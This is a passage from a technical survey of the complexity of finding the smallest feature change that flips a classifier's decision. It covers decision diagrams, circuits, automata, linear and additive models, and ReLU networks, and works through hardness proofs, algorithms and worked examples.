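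Free diagrams, in which no path tests a feature twice, satisfy this condition by definition. Without it, the calculation can underestimate or overestimate the smallest change. Suppose a diagram's root tests feature 1 and returns 0 if it is absent. If it is present, a second node tests feature 1 again and returns 1 if it is absent and 0 if it is present. No instance can get the label 1, yet from the instance 0 the calculation returns a minimum of one flip, because it treats feature 1 as present at the root and absent at the second node. If we swap the second node's two leaves, the true minimum is one flip, but the calculation returns two because it counts the same flip twice.

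Repeated tests are easy to remove from a decision tree. Only one path leads to each node, so we can delete any test whose result follows from earlier tests on that path. In a decision diagram, several paths with different earlier test results may lead to the same node. Removing a repeated test then requires a separate copy of the node for each set of earlier results, and the number of copies can grow exponentially.

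We should not expect to find a fast algorithm for MCR on diagrams with unlimited retesting, because they can represent any CNF formula at about the same size. The diagram checks the clauses in order. Within each clause, it tests the variables in turn and moves to the next clause as soon as one of them makes the clause true. It returns 0 if none does, and 1 once every clause is true. For example, the formula "(feature 1 or feature 2) and (not feature 1 or feature 3)" takes four test nodes, and some paths test feature 1 twice. MCR is NP-complete for CNF classifiers, by Audemard and colleagues' reduction from SAT, so it is also NP-complete for these diagrams.

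Ordered diagrams are free diagrams in which every path tests its features in the same order (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2024, *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*). The hollyhock tree is ordered, with the order 2, 1, 3, 4. A diagram that tests feature 2 before feature 3 on one branch and after it on another is free but not ordered. The fast method comes from work on ordered diagrams. Shi and colleagues give the same recurrence for them and credit the linear-time result to Shih, Choi and Darwiche's *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers*. Barceló and colleagues extended the setting to free diagrams and called most of their proofs, including this one, relatively routine.

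### Numbers and thresholds

Decision trees trained on real data usually compare numbers with thresholds, and often test the same number more than once on a path. Suppose a bank's tree first requires an income above €20,000. It then grants the loan if the applicant's debts are at most €5,000, and otherwise only if the income is above €40,000. An applicant with an income of €18,000 and debts of €9,000 can get the loan by changing only one feature, raising their income above €40,000. The bottom-up calculation would count income twice, once for each threshold, and return 2 instead of 1.

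Going through the leaves one by one avoids the error. The tests on the path to a leaf leave an interval of permitted values for each feature. For each leaf with another label, we count the features whose current value lies outside the interval, and the smallest count is the minimum change. Here one "grant" leaf requires an income above €20,000 and debts of at most €5,000, which takes two changes. The other requires an income above €40,000 and debts above €5,000, which takes one. Any value inside the interval will do as the new one. The total work is at most the number of leaves times the length of the longest path. (In a random forest the label depends on one leaf in every tree, so this method does not carry over.)

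The same pass through the leaves also finds every subset-minimal contrastive set. Each leaf with a different label gives the set of features whose values fall outside that leaf's intervals, and the subset-minimal sets are those that contain no other set from this collection. For the hollyhock tree at 0000, the two leaves labeled 1 give {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}. A tree therefore has no more of these sets than it has leaves, and *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2021) proves that a polynomial-time method finds them all. By contrast, finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for trees.

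Merged branches make numeric and categorical features harder to handle. Huang and colleagues study decision graphs in which a path may test a feature several times, provided the tests are consistent with each other. To check whether a set of features is contrastive, we search for a path to another label that departs from x only on those features. Because the tests on a path are consistent, some instance always follows it, so the greedy procedure finds a subset-minimal set in polynomial time.

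Finding the smallest change can be NP-hard even when no path through a decision graph contradicts itself. This follows from vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every line has a chosen end. Vertex cover is NP-hard even if at most three lines meet at each point. Each point becomes a feature with eight values, which represent the settings of three on/off switches, one for each of its lines. All switches start off. The decision graph goes through the lines, checks the switch for that line at each end, and returns 0 if it finds a line with both switches off, and 1 otherwise. No path checks the same switch twice, so no path contradicts itself. Turning on all three switches of a point counts as changing one feature, so the minimum change equals the size of the smallest vertex cover.

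The smallest change can again be found quickly if the graph follows a stricter rule on retesting features. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* describes "weak test-once" graphs, in which a node may test a feature again only if every value the node distinguishes is still possible there. All paths to the node then leave the same values possible for that feature. If x's value is no longer among them, the calculation has already counted the change at an earlier test and adds nothing at this node. The vertex-cover graph breaks this rule because different paths to the same node have already fixed different switches.

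### Listing every minimum change

A person who cannot make one change may be able to make another of the same size, so it helps to list all the smallest changes. Audemard and colleagues prove that one can list all nearest instances of a decision tree with polynomial delay, meaning that it takes polynomial time to find each new instance or determine that none remain. They first compute the costs, then prune the tree to the branches that achieve the minimum at their node. Every remaining path leads to a nearest instance.

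For example, the instance 1101 is a hollyhock with features 1, 2 and 4, and its nearest non-hollyhocks are one flip away. In the branch with feature 2, the plant must lose feature 1. In the branch without feature 2, removing that feature is enough, because the plant has no large flowers and so fails the test for feature 3. Pruning keeps both branches, and the list consists of 0101 and 1001.

With yes/no features, each leaf of a tree contributes at most one nearest instance, so there are no more nearest instances than leaves. A merged diagram can have far more. The 40-node diagram for the 20 pairs has 2^20 = 1,048,576 instances nearest to the all-zero instance, since each pair allows two choices. Listing them all is slow, but the pruned diagram still gives each next instance after at most 40 steps.

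For features with more than two values, *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* gives an algorithm that also determines the new values. It first finds the smallest sets of features that can flip the decision, then derives conditions on their values. Any change that violates one of these conditions flips the decision.

### From diagrams to circuits

Decision diagrams belong to a wider family of classifiers written as logical circuits, which consist of AND and OR gates with negation only at the inputs. Arenas and colleagues call a circuit decomposable if the inputs of each AND gate share no features, and deterministic if no instance makes two inputs of the same OR gate true. Circuits with both properties are called d-DNNF (deterministic decomposable negation normal form) circuits.

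Every free diagram translates into such a circuit of about the same size. A node that tests feature i becomes "feature i is present and the 1-branch accepts, or feature i is absent and the 0-branch accepts". The two halves of the OR can't both be true, and the two sides of each AND share no features because no later node tests i.

If x has label 0, decomposability alone allows a fast answer. For each part of the circuit, compute the smallest number of features of x that must change to make it true. This number is 0 for an input that agrees with x and 1 otherwise. An AND gate adds the numbers of its inputs, and an OR gate takes the smallest. The hollyhock formula y1 ∧ (y2 ∨ (y3 ∧ y4)) is decomposable but not deterministic, because a plant with features 2, 3 and 4 makes both sides of the OR true. For x = 0000, the inner AND needs 2 changes, the OR needs min(1, 2) = 1, and the output needs 1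 + 1 = 2.

If x has label 1, we need the nearest instance that the circuit rejects. Negating the circuit would swap its AND and OR gates and could destroy decomposability, so we count accepted instances instead. Let A_j be the number of accepted instances at distance j from x, and let C(n, j) be the total number of instances at that distance, which is the number of ways to choose j of the n features. The minimum change is the smallest j for which A_j is less than C(n, j).

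We can find all the A_j at once by giving each gate a polynomial in which the coefficient of t^j is the number of accepted settings of the gate's features at distance j from x. An input has the polynomial 1 if it agrees with x and t if it does not. An AND gate multiplies the polynomials of its inputs, which is correct because those inputs share no features. An OR gate adds them, and determinism ensures that no instance is counted twice. Before adding, we multiply each side's polynomial by 1 + t for every feature that appears only on the other side, because that feature may keep its value or change.

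For the hollyhock classifier, a deterministic version is y1 ∧ (y2 ∨ (¬y2 ∧ y3 ∧ y4)). At x = 1101:

- The left side of the OR is y2, which agrees with x. Features 3 and 4 are free, so its polynomial is (1 + t)² = 1 + 2t + t².
- On the right side, ¬y2 and y3 disagree with x and y4 agrees, so its polynomial is t · t · 1 = t².
- The OR adds them to 1 + 2t + 2t², and y1 agrees with x, so the output has the same polynomial.

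The circuit accepts one instance at distance 0, two at distance 1 and two at distance 2. Four instances lie at distance 1, so it rejects the other two. The minimum change is therefore 1, and exactly two changes of that size flip the prediction, which matches the list above. The method takes polynomial time for every d-DNNF circuit, without the SAT calls that the general Opt-FOIL procedure makes.

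Without determinism, the addition at OR gates counts some instances more than once, and finding the smallest change from label 1 to label 0 becomes hard. Shi and colleagues prove the hardness for formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which are ORs of ANDs and hence decomposable once contradictory terms are dropped. Their proof adds a new feature to a DNF formula f and uses a classifier that returns 1 if f is true or the new feature is present. Every instance with the new feature therefore has label 1, and it can be changed to label 0 only if some assignment makes f false. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-complete. Going from 0 to 1 only requires finding the term that needs the fewest flips.

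Shi and colleagues use sentential decision diagrams, a subclass of d-DNNF circuits that can be negated in linear time. They compiled two small neural networks that distinguish handwritten ones from twos in images of 256 black or white pixels. The networks had similar test accuracies, 98.18% and 96.93%. Over all 2^256 possible inputs, however, the smallest change that flips the label averages 11.77 pixels in one network and only 3.62 in the other. On the test images, which are the inputs that matter in use, the gap was smaller, at 4.47 against 2.61. The hard step in this approach is compilation, since compiling even a single neuron into an ordered diagram is NP-hard in general.

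### Finite automata

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. It accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. Programs use automata to search text and to screen network traffic. For strings of a fixed length n, an automaton is a classifier with n features, one for each position, and the symbol at a position is the value of that feature.

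To turn the automaton into a diagram, we make n + 1 copies of each state, one for each number of symbols read so far, from 0 to n. The copy of state q after i symbols tests position i + 1. If reading a symbol would take the automaton from q to r, the edge for that symbol leads to the copy of r after i + 1 symbols. The copies after n symbols are the leaves. Every path tests every position once, in order, so this is an ordered diagram with many-valued features. With m states and an alphabet of s symbols, the bottom-up calculation takes time proportional to n · m · s.

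*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) gives an example of an automaton that rejects the string accc. It accepts abcd and any b followed by one or more c's, among other strings. If the first symbol stays a, reaching an accepted string, such as abcd, takes at least two changes. If the first symbol becomes b, the rest can stay, so one change gives the accepted string bccc. The minimum number of changes from the root is therefore min(0 + 2, 1 + 0) = 1.

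The construction assumes a deterministic automaton, which has only one possible move for each state and symbol. A nondeterministic automaton may have several, and it accepts if any sequence of moves ends in an accepting state. As with circuits, the minimum change is still easy to find for a rejected string, by finding the path to an accepting state that changes the fewest symbols. MCR is NP-hard for an accepted string, because a nondeterministic automaton can branch to any term of a DNF formula at the start and then check that term symbol by symbol.

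Edit-distance algorithms already compute the smallest number of replacements, so Cuartas Granada and colleagues focus on the other explanations. For a deterministic automaton, they find one subset-minimal contrastive set or one subset-minimal sufficient reason in time proportional to s · m · n². They also let a position hold a whole string instead of one symbol, so the length can vary.

They argue that the minimum change can be a poor explanation of a rejection, and prove that it can be arbitrarily large while every subset-minimal sufficient reason stays small. For example, if an automaton accepts only the string of twenty ones, the string of twenty zeros needs twenty changes to be accepted, but any single zero is enough to explain the rejection.

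Listing all the explanations takes longer, since there can be exponentially many. Cuartas Granada and colleagues tested their method on random automata, DNA sequences, mazes and a set of 98 signatures of malicious network traffic. The signatures formed a nondeterministic automaton with 30,590 states. Across the benchmarks, an input had on average 255 subset-minimal contrastive sets, eight of them with a single position. About 1,000 of the maze instances reached the ten-minute limit before the list was complete.

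## What does it cost for linear and additive models?

A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features that are present, and compares the total with a threshold. With weights w1, …, wn and a constant b, it returns 1 when

> w1x1 + … + wnxn + b ≥ 0

and 0 otherwise. Logistic regression with a cutoff of one half works this way, as do many points-based credit scorecards. Flipping a feature moves the sum by the same amount whatever values the other features have. The smallest change therefore consists of the flips that move the sum furthest in the right direction.

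### The greedy method

Suppose x has label 1, so the sum has to fall below 0. Barceló and colleagues score each feature by how much flipping it lowers the sum, which is w_i if the feature is present and −w_i if it is absent. The method sorts the features by score and flips them from the highest score down until the label changes. If it runs out of positive scores first, no change can flip the label. If x has label 0, the scores measure how much each flip raises the sum, which has to reach at least 0.

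With w = (3, −5, −2), b = 6 and x = (1, 0, 1), the sum is 3 − 2 + 6 = 7, so the label is 1. The scores are 3, 5 and −2. Flipping feature 2 lowers the sum to 2, and flipping feature 1 as well lowers it to −1, so the minimum change is two features. Flipping feature 3 too would raise the sum to 1 and restore the original label.

An exchange argument shows that the method is correct. Let G be the k features with the highest scores, leaving out any whose score is not positive, and let C be any other set of at most k features. Flipping C lowers the sum by the total of its scores. Removing features without a positive score from C can't reduce this total. If C still contains a feature outside G, then G has k features and at least one of them is missing from C. Replacing the outside feature with the missing one can't reduce the total either, because the missing one's score is at least as high. Repeating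 this swap turns C into a subset of G. Since all scores in G are positive, flipping G lowers the sum at least as much as flipping the original C. So if flipping G doesn't change the label, flipping any other set of at most k features won't either.

The hollyhock classifier is also linear. It returns 1 exactly when 3y1 + 2y2 + y3 + y4 − 5 ≥ 0. At 0000 the sum is −5, and flipping features 1, 2, 3 and 4 raises it by 3, 2, 1 and 1 respectively. The method flips features 1 and 2, which brings the sum to 0 and gives the instance 1100.

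With a suitable sorting method, the whole calculation takes time linear in the size of the model. It also avoids compiling the model into a decision diagram, which is computationally demanding.

### When changes have different costs

The exchange argument relies on every flip counting equally. In practice, paying off a credit card may be much easier than changing jobs. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, state MCR with a general cost of change instead of the number of changed features. They note that the right cost depends heavily on the application and may require expert knowledge.

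Suppose an applicant is 10 points short of a loan and can make any of three changes. One adds 7 points at a cost of 5, and the other two each add 5 points at a cost of 4. Choosing changes by most points first, or by most points per unit of cost, selects the 7-point change and then a 5-point one, for a total cost of 9. But the two 5-point changes together are enough, and their total cost is only 8.

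This task is the minimum knapsack problem, which is to choose items with the lowest total cost whose values add up to at least a required amount. The ordinary knapsack problem is to choose items with the highest total value whose total weight stays within a limit. *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) uses the ordinary problem in a hardness proof for a different explanation problem and credits its NP-hardness to Karp (1972). In the loan setting, each item becomes a feature, with the item's value as the feature's weight in the classifier and the item's weight as its cost of change. If no features are present at the start and b = −V, some change within the cost limit flips the label exactly when some choice of items within the weight limit has a total value of at least V. A polynomial-time method for unequal costs would therefore solve knapsack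 too.

Decision trees do not have this problem. The bottom-up calculation adds 1 for each flip, and it works just as well if it adds the flipped feature's cost instead. Linear models are harder because flipping one feature changes how many points the others must supply.

For linear models, however, the hardness requires large numbers. If the costs are whole numbers, we can fill in a table whose entry for j and c is the most points that the first j features can supply at a total cost of at most c. Each entry is the larger of two numbers:

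- the entry for j − 1 and c, which leaves feature j alone;
- the entry for j − 1 and c − c_j, plus feature j's points, which changes feature j at its cost c_j.

The answer is the smallest cost c at which changes to any of the n features can together add enough points to flip the prediction. In the loan example, changes with a total cost of 7 can add at most 7 points, while a total cost of 8 can add 10, so the answer is 8.

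With a thousand features and costs from 1 to 10, the table has at most about ten million entries. With 30-digit costs, it could need more than 10^30 columns. The method is pseudo-polynomial, meaning that its running time is polynomial in the size of the numbers but not in their number of digits. A similar table indexed by points works when the points are small whole numbers, as on many scorecards.

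Even with large numbers, we can get as close to the cheapest change as we like. Artelt and colleagues call a method a c-approximation if its answer never costs more than c times the optimum. For minimum knapsack, rounding gives such a method for every c above 1. To stay within a factor of 1 + ε:

1. Guess the most expensive feature in the cheapest change, with cost m, and discard all features that cost more.
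2. Round each remaining cost up to a multiple of εm/n, and fill in the table using these multiples as the unit.
3. Repeat for every possible guess and keep the cheapest change found.

For the correct guess, rounding adds at most εm/n per feature, so at most εm in total. The optimum is at least m, so the error is at most a fraction ε of it. The running time is polynomial in n and 1/ε, so an answer within 1% of the optimum is feasible to compute.

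### When there are more than two labels

With three or more labels, a linear classifier computes one sum for each label and returns the label with the highest sum. To find the smallest change that flips the prediction to any other label, we can run the greedy method once for each other label, using the differences between its weights and those of the predicted label, and keep the smallest result.

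Reaching one *particular* label is harder because its sum must exceed every other label's, which adds one inequality per rival. The features that help most against one rival may do little against another. As with decision graphs, a reduction from vertex cover shows that the task is NP-hard, even when all feature changes count equally. Each point of the network becomes a feature, and each line becomes a rival label whose sum is 1/2 minus the number of its ends that are present. The target label's sum is always 0. If no features are present at the start, the target wins once every line has at least one end present, so the smallest change is the smallest vertex cover.

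The same divide appears in *FAME* (2026), a method for explaining neural networks, when it selects as many features as possible that can vary without changing the label. This selection is easy with two labels, because the method's estimates then give a single linear constraint, but it is NP-hard with more labels. Even two inequalities can make a problem hard, since MCR is NP-hard for two linear models that vote together.

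### Replacing weights with functions

The greedy method requires each feature's contribution to be independent of the others, but the contribution doesn't have to be linear. A generalized additive model replaces each w_i·x_i with a function f_i(x_i), which can rise and fall as the feature's value changes. The model returns 1 when b + f_1(x_1) + … + f_n(x_n) ≥ 0. Such models are popular because people can plot each function to see how that feature affects the result.

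*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) extends the greedy method to these models. If x has label 1, a feature's score is its current contribution minus the lowest contribution it can make. If x has label 0, the score is the highest contribution it can make minus the current one. As before, the method changes the features with the highest scores first, and the exchange argument still holds.

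For example, suppose a refused applicant's total is −5. Paying off all debts would add 4 points. Moving to the highest income band would add 2, and so would having lived at the same address for one to five years, which scores higher in this model than shorter or longer periods. Paying off the debts adds the most, so it is applied first and brings the total to −1. Either of the other changes then brings it to 1, so the minimum is two changes.

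The only new work is finding the highest and lowest value of each function. The difficulty depends on the type of function and on the values that the feature can take. Bassan and colleagues compare three types of function:

- splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces, here of degree at most three;
- neural networks with a single input, which make up a neural additive model;
- boosted trees, which are weighted sums of decision trees that all test the same feature, as in an explainable boosting machine.

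They report the following costs for MCR.

| Function | A fixed number of listed values | Whole numbers in a large range | Real numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splines | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Neural networks | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Boosted trees | Polynomial | NP-complete (reported) | NP-complete (reported) |

If there are only a few possible values, we can try them all, whatever the type of function. For a spline, we only need to check the ends of each piece and the points where the curve turns. If only whole numbers are allowed, we check the nearest whole numbers on either side of each turning point.

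For neural networks, MCR is NP-complete even when the model has just one feature, so that the only task is to find a value that flips the label. The proof encodes n yes/no variables as the binary digits of a whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1. The network extracts these digits one at a time, starting with the highest. For a whole number r, the difference max(0, r − 2^j + 1) − max(0, r − 2^j) is 1 if r is at least 2^j and 0 otherwise. The network computes this difference to get the digit, subtracts 2^j from r if the digit is 1, and moves on to the next digit. Further layers evaluate a logical formula on the digits, so finding a number that flips the output amounts to satisfying the formula.

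The hardness result for boosted trees does not appear to hold. Its proof uses the test "x ≥ 2^j" to read binary digit j of x, but this test can give the wrong digit. For example, 8 is at least 4, but its binary form, 1000, has a 0 in the fours place. Also, a sum of trees that all test the same single feature is a step function that can change only at the trees' thresholds. Checking one allowed value in each step finds the sum's highest and lowest values in polynomial time, and the greedy method can then use these values to find the smallest change. In a neural network, by contrast, each layer can fold the output of the previous one, so even a small network can have exponentially many pieces.

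Bassan and colleagues suggest avoiding the hard cases by sorting each feature's values into a limited number of bins, as many users of additive models already do. The minimum change is then exact for the binned model, though not necessarily for a model trained on the original values.

### When features interact

A purely additive model can't represent that debts matter more when income is low. Modelers often add functions of two or more features to capture such interactions, but then the greedy method no longer always finds the smallest change. Suppose the sum is 9. Flipping feature 3 lowers it by 4, flipping feature 1 or 2 alone does nothing, and flipping 1 and 2 together lowers it by 10. The greedy method picks feature 3 first, but the smallest change is {1, 2}.

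MCR is NP-hard for additive models even when each function depends on only two features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* shows how to write any OR of short ANDs as an additive model, with one function for each AND and a constant of −1/2. For vertex cover, each feature represents a vertex, and each edge has a function that equals 1 if both its endpoints are absent and 0 otherwise. With no features present, the label is 1. It becomes 0 only when every edge has an endpoint present, so the smallest change that flips the label is a minimum vertex cover.

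The paper's algorithm for minimum contrastive sets requires sparse interactions. It links any two features that appear in the same function and merges linked features into groups of at most s features. No function spans two groups, so the groups contribute independently. A set of features can flip the label exactly when the largest shifts it allows in each group add up to a change big enough to cross the threshold.

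If the features are yes/no and s is small, we can find the minimum without a solver. For each group, we try every combination of flips and record the largest drop in the sum for each number of flips. We then combine the groups one at a time, keeping the largest drop for each total number of flips. In the example with the sum of 9, one flip lowers the sum by at most 4 and two flips can lower it by 10, so the minimum is 2.

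With neural networks and real-valued features, even the largest shift within one group is hard to compute. The paper's algorithm therefore uses a neural network verifier to find lower and upper bounds on each shift. It then solves two integer programs:

- With the lower bounds, the program finds a set that certainly flips the label, so its size is an upper limit on the minimum.
- With the upper bounds, the program gives a lower limit on the minimum.

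If the two sizes are equal, the algorithm has found a minimum set. Otherwise, it halves the remaining uncertainty about each shift and tries again. The number of rounds grows linearly with the size of the model, but each round calls solvers for NP-hard problems, so the running time may still be exponential.

The paper has no such algorithm for contrastive sets in models with many overlapping interactions. Its method for sufficient reasons in these models allows a shared feature to take a different value in each function. This is safe for sufficient reasons, because if even inconsistent values can't flip the label, no real instance can. But for contrastive sets, the method can report a change that no real instance could make, because the shared feature would need several values at once.

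In the paper's example, two functions share feature 2. When feature 2 is 0, they contribute −2 and 3, and when it is 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The sum is 1 either way, so changing feature 2 alone never flips the label. But if the first function uses 0 and the second uses 1, the sum is −4, and the method would wrongly count {2} as contrastive. The relaxed problem still gives a lower bound on the minimum change, since it allows every real change along with the impossible ones. Confirming that a proposed set works requires a separate check on the whole model.

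## Why is it hard for neural networks?

The greedy method for linear models works because each flip moves the sum by a fixed amount. With hidden ReLU units, the effect of a flip depends on which other features we have already flipped, because once a unit's weighted sum has fallen to 0, lowering it further doesn't change the unit's output. The proof by Barceló and colleagues that MCR is NP-complete for these networks has two parts.

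It is easy to show that MCR is in NP for any model that runs in polynomial time, and a neural network does. One run takes a multiplication and an addition per weight, and with rational weights the numbers stay short enough for this to take polynomial time. The output unit returns 1 if its weighted sum is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. (Training usually uses a smooth sigmoid instead, but a cutoff of one half gives the same labels.) Sufficient reasons are harder to check, because for a network even deciding whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason is coNP-complete.

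### Logic gates made of ReLU units

The hard half relies on the fact that ReLU units can act as logic gates when their inputs are 0 or 1:

- NOT x is max(0, 1 − x).
- The AND of r inputs is max(0, x1 + … + xr − (r − 1)), which is 1 if all the inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise.
- OR follows from the other two, because "a or b" means "not (not a and not b)".

Connections in a network run only from one layer to the next. If a gate needs a value from more than one layer back, a chain of units computing max(0, x) carries the value forward unchanged. Connections that the circuit lacks get weight 0. The output unit tests whether 2z − 1 ≥ 0, where z is the circuit's result. This construction turns any logical circuit into an equivalent network in polynomial time.

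A CNF formula is such a circuit, so the hardness of MCR for CNF classifiers also applies to networks. Barceló and colleagues instead reduce from vertex cover, which shows that MCR is hard even for much simpler networks.

### The vertex cover reduction

Vertex cover, which earlier reductions also used, is the problem of finding the fewest vertices of a graph that include at least one end of every edge. Again each vertex becomes a feature. The classifier is now the AND of the clauses "x_u or x_v" for all edges, so it returns 1 exactly when the features set to 1 form a cover. The all-zero instance gets the label 0 as long as the graph has an edge, so the smallest change that flips its label is to set the features of a smallest cover to 1.

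The network built from the gates above has four hidden layers, but one is enough. That layer has one unit for each edge (u, v), max(0, 1 − x_u − x_v), which outputs 1 if neither end of the edge is chosen and 0 otherwise. The network should output 1 exactly when minus the sum of these units is at least 0.

For a triangle, with vertices 1, 2 and 3 and an edge between each pair, the network has three hidden units.

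| Instance | Edge 1–2 | Edge 1–3 | Edge 2–3 | Minus the sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The instances 010 and 001 also leave one edge uncovered, so no single flip changes the label. The minimum change from 000 is 2, the size of the smallest cover. Flipping feature 1 raises the output sum by 2, then flipping feature 2 raises it by 1, and then flipping feature 3 adds nothing.

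Even a greedy method that recomputes the gains after every flip fails on the following graph with seven vertices. A centre c is joined to a1, a2 and a3, and each of these is joined to its own outer vertex, b1, b2 or b3. Flipping c switches off three hidden units, more than any other flip, so the greedy method starts there. It then needs three more flips to cover the outer edges, four in total, whereas flipping only a1, a2 and a3 covers all the edges.

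### Restrictions that do not help

A network without a hidden layer is a linear model, for which the greedy method works. The triangle construction has a single hidden layer, so MCR is NP-complete with just one. Its weights are all 0 or −1 and its constants are 0 or 1, whereas the hard cases for linear models with unequal costs use large numbers. Each hidden unit depends on two features. As before, we can limit the graphs to three edges per vertex, so that each feature affects at most three hidden units.

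The networks are also monotone, so switching a feature on never turns the label from 1 back to 0. Monotonicity makes two related tasks easy. To check whether any change flips the label from 0 to 1, we run the network once with every feature on. The greedy procedure for subset-minimal changes then needs only one more run per feature, because switching on all the features in a set shows whether the set is contrastive. However, the change the greedy procedure finds may not be the smallest.

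The problem also stays hard when the number of hidden units is limited, if the weights can be large. Suppose each feature is assigned a whole number, and s is the sum of the numbers for the features that are on. A network with two hidden units, max(0, V − s) and max(0, s − V), can return 1 exactly when s equals a target V. Deciding whether any change to the all-zero instance flips its label is then the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete. As with knapsack, filling in a table solves it quickly when the numbers are small.

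### How close can a fast method get?

For the networks built from graphs, a simple method never uses more than twice the minimum number of flips. It picks any edge whose hidden unit still outputs 1, switches on the features for both ends of that edge, and repeats until no such edge remains. No two picked edges share an end, and every cover must include at least one end of each, so the minimum number of flips is at least the number of picked edges, and the method makes two flips per picked edge.

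This guarantee no longer holds when the clauses get longer. A unit max(0, 1 − x_1 − … − x_r) outputs 1 only if all r of its features are off. With such units, the network encodes the hitting set problem, which is to choose as few elements as possible while including at least one from every set in a given collection. The three sufficient reasons for the hollyhock instance 0000 form such a collection, and its smallest hitting set is {1, 2}.

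Hitting set is the set cover problem with the roles of sets and elements exchanged, and it has the same limit on approximation. Weng and colleagues use this limit in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) to prove that, for networks with N hidden units, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a change within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln N of the smallest unless P = NP. Here o(1) shrinks to 0 as N grows. The inputs in this theorem are yes/no, so it does concern the number of changed features. The logarithm grows slowly, from about 6.9 for a thousand units to 13.8 for a million. For these covering networks, repeatedly flipping the feature that switches off the most remaining units gives a change within a factor of ln N + 1 of the smallest, so the limit is nearly exact.

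The problem is much harder when clauses can contain negated variables. For the clause "feature 1 or not feature 2 or feature 3", the unit is max(0, 1 − x1 − (1 − x2) − x3), or max(0, x2 − x1 − x3), which outputs 1 only when the clause fails. One hidden layer with one unit per clause therefore represents any CNF formula. Deciding whether *any* change flips the output is then NP-hard, by Audemard and colleagues' reduction from SAT. A method with a guaranteed approximation factor, however large, would also solve SAT, because it would have to return a flipping instance whenever one exists.

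Finding a change close to the smallest is hard even when we already know a change that works. For example, we can take a formula with 100 variables that is false when all of them are 0, and add 10,000 extra features. The classifier returns 1 if the formula is true or if all the extra features are on. We can write this in CNF with one clause for each pair of an original clause and an extra feature. From the all-zero instance, switching on all the extra features always flips the label. If the formula is satisfiable, the smallest change has at most 100 features, and otherwise it has exactly 10,000. A method that always came within a factor of 99 of the minimum would find a change of at most 9,900 features in the satisfiable case, so we could use it to decide whether the formula is satisfiable. The same argument rules out larger factors if we add more extra features.

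### Binarized networks

Binarized networks have weights of −1 or 1 and units with only two possible outputs, which saves memory and energy and makes them suitable for pure SAT encodings. But the worst case is no easier. In the triangle network, we can replace each ReLU unit with one that fires when x_u + x_v is at least 1, and let the output unit fire when all three do, without changing the classifier. This assumes some connections may be missing. If every unit must connect to every unit in the next layer, we can add a layer with duplicate units and give the duplicates opposite weights so that unwanted connections cancel out.

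### Real-valued inputs and other distances

Much of the research on hardness for neural networks concerns real-valued inputs and often measures distance differently. The triangle network shows how much this matters. Suppose each of its three features can take any value from 0 to 1, and all start at 0.

| Quantity to minimize | Minimum | An instance that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changed features | 2 | (1, 1, 0) |
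| Total change, added over all features (the ℓ1 distance) | 1.5 | (½, ½, ½) |
| Largest change to any one feature (the ℓ∞ distance) | 0.5 | (½, ½, ½) |

For a network built from any graph in this way, the label is 1 exactly when y_u + y_v ≥ 1 for every edge. These inequalities are linear, so linear programming can minimize either the total change or the largest change to any one feature in polynomial time. Minimizing the number of changed features is still NP-hard, because raising every changed feature to 1 keeps the label at 1 and turns the problem back into vertex cover. A hardness result for one distance therefore doesn't necessarily imply hardness for another.

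Verification means checking whether some input within given limits produces an output within given limits. Katz and colleagues tested *Reluplex* (2017), a solver for such problems, on networks for aircraft collision avoidance. They checked, for example, whether the network always advises "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. The input limits there are ranges for distance, angle and speed, and any number of inputs may vary at once.

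Katz and colleagues argue that verification is NP-complete, using a reduction from SAT with at most three variables per clause. With real inputs, the network has to rule out values such as ½, which are neither true nor false. Their gadget requires max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to be at most ε, for a small ε. They intended this to force x close to 0 or 1, but at x = ½ both terms are 0 and the condition holds. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, point out the flaw and repair it with the condition

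> max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) = ½,

which holds only at 0 and 1. (Katz and colleagues also repaired the gadget in a later version.) The proofs mix ReLU units with units that output z itself, but this is no loophole. As *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains, z equals max(0, z) − max(0, −z), so two ReLU units can replace each such unit.

The original argument for membership in NP also had a gap, because a real number may need infinitely many digits, in which case it can't serve as short evidence. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of the active ReLU units as evidence. Given this list, every unit follows a linear rule, and linear programming decides in polynomial time whether a suitable input exists. If the evidence also lists the features that may change, the same argument shows that MCR with real-valued features is in NP.

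A consequence is that verification takes polynomial time when the number of ReLU units is bounded, since we can try every list. MCR does not become easy in this case. Take three features that start at 0 and can rise to 1, and let the classifier return 1 when

> 3y1 + 5y2 + 6y3 ≥ 8 and 7y1 + 5y2 + 4y3 ≥ 12.

Two ReLU units are enough to check this. Adding the inequalities gives y1 + y2 + y3 ≥ 2, so if only two features change, both must rise to 1. The first inequality then requires the numbers for those two features, taken from 3, 5 and 6, to add up to at least 8, and the second requires at most 8, so the features must be 1 and 2. For longer lists, choosing exactly k numbers with a given sum is NP-complete. Without a limit on the number of changes, the question would be trivial, because raising every feature to 1 always works.

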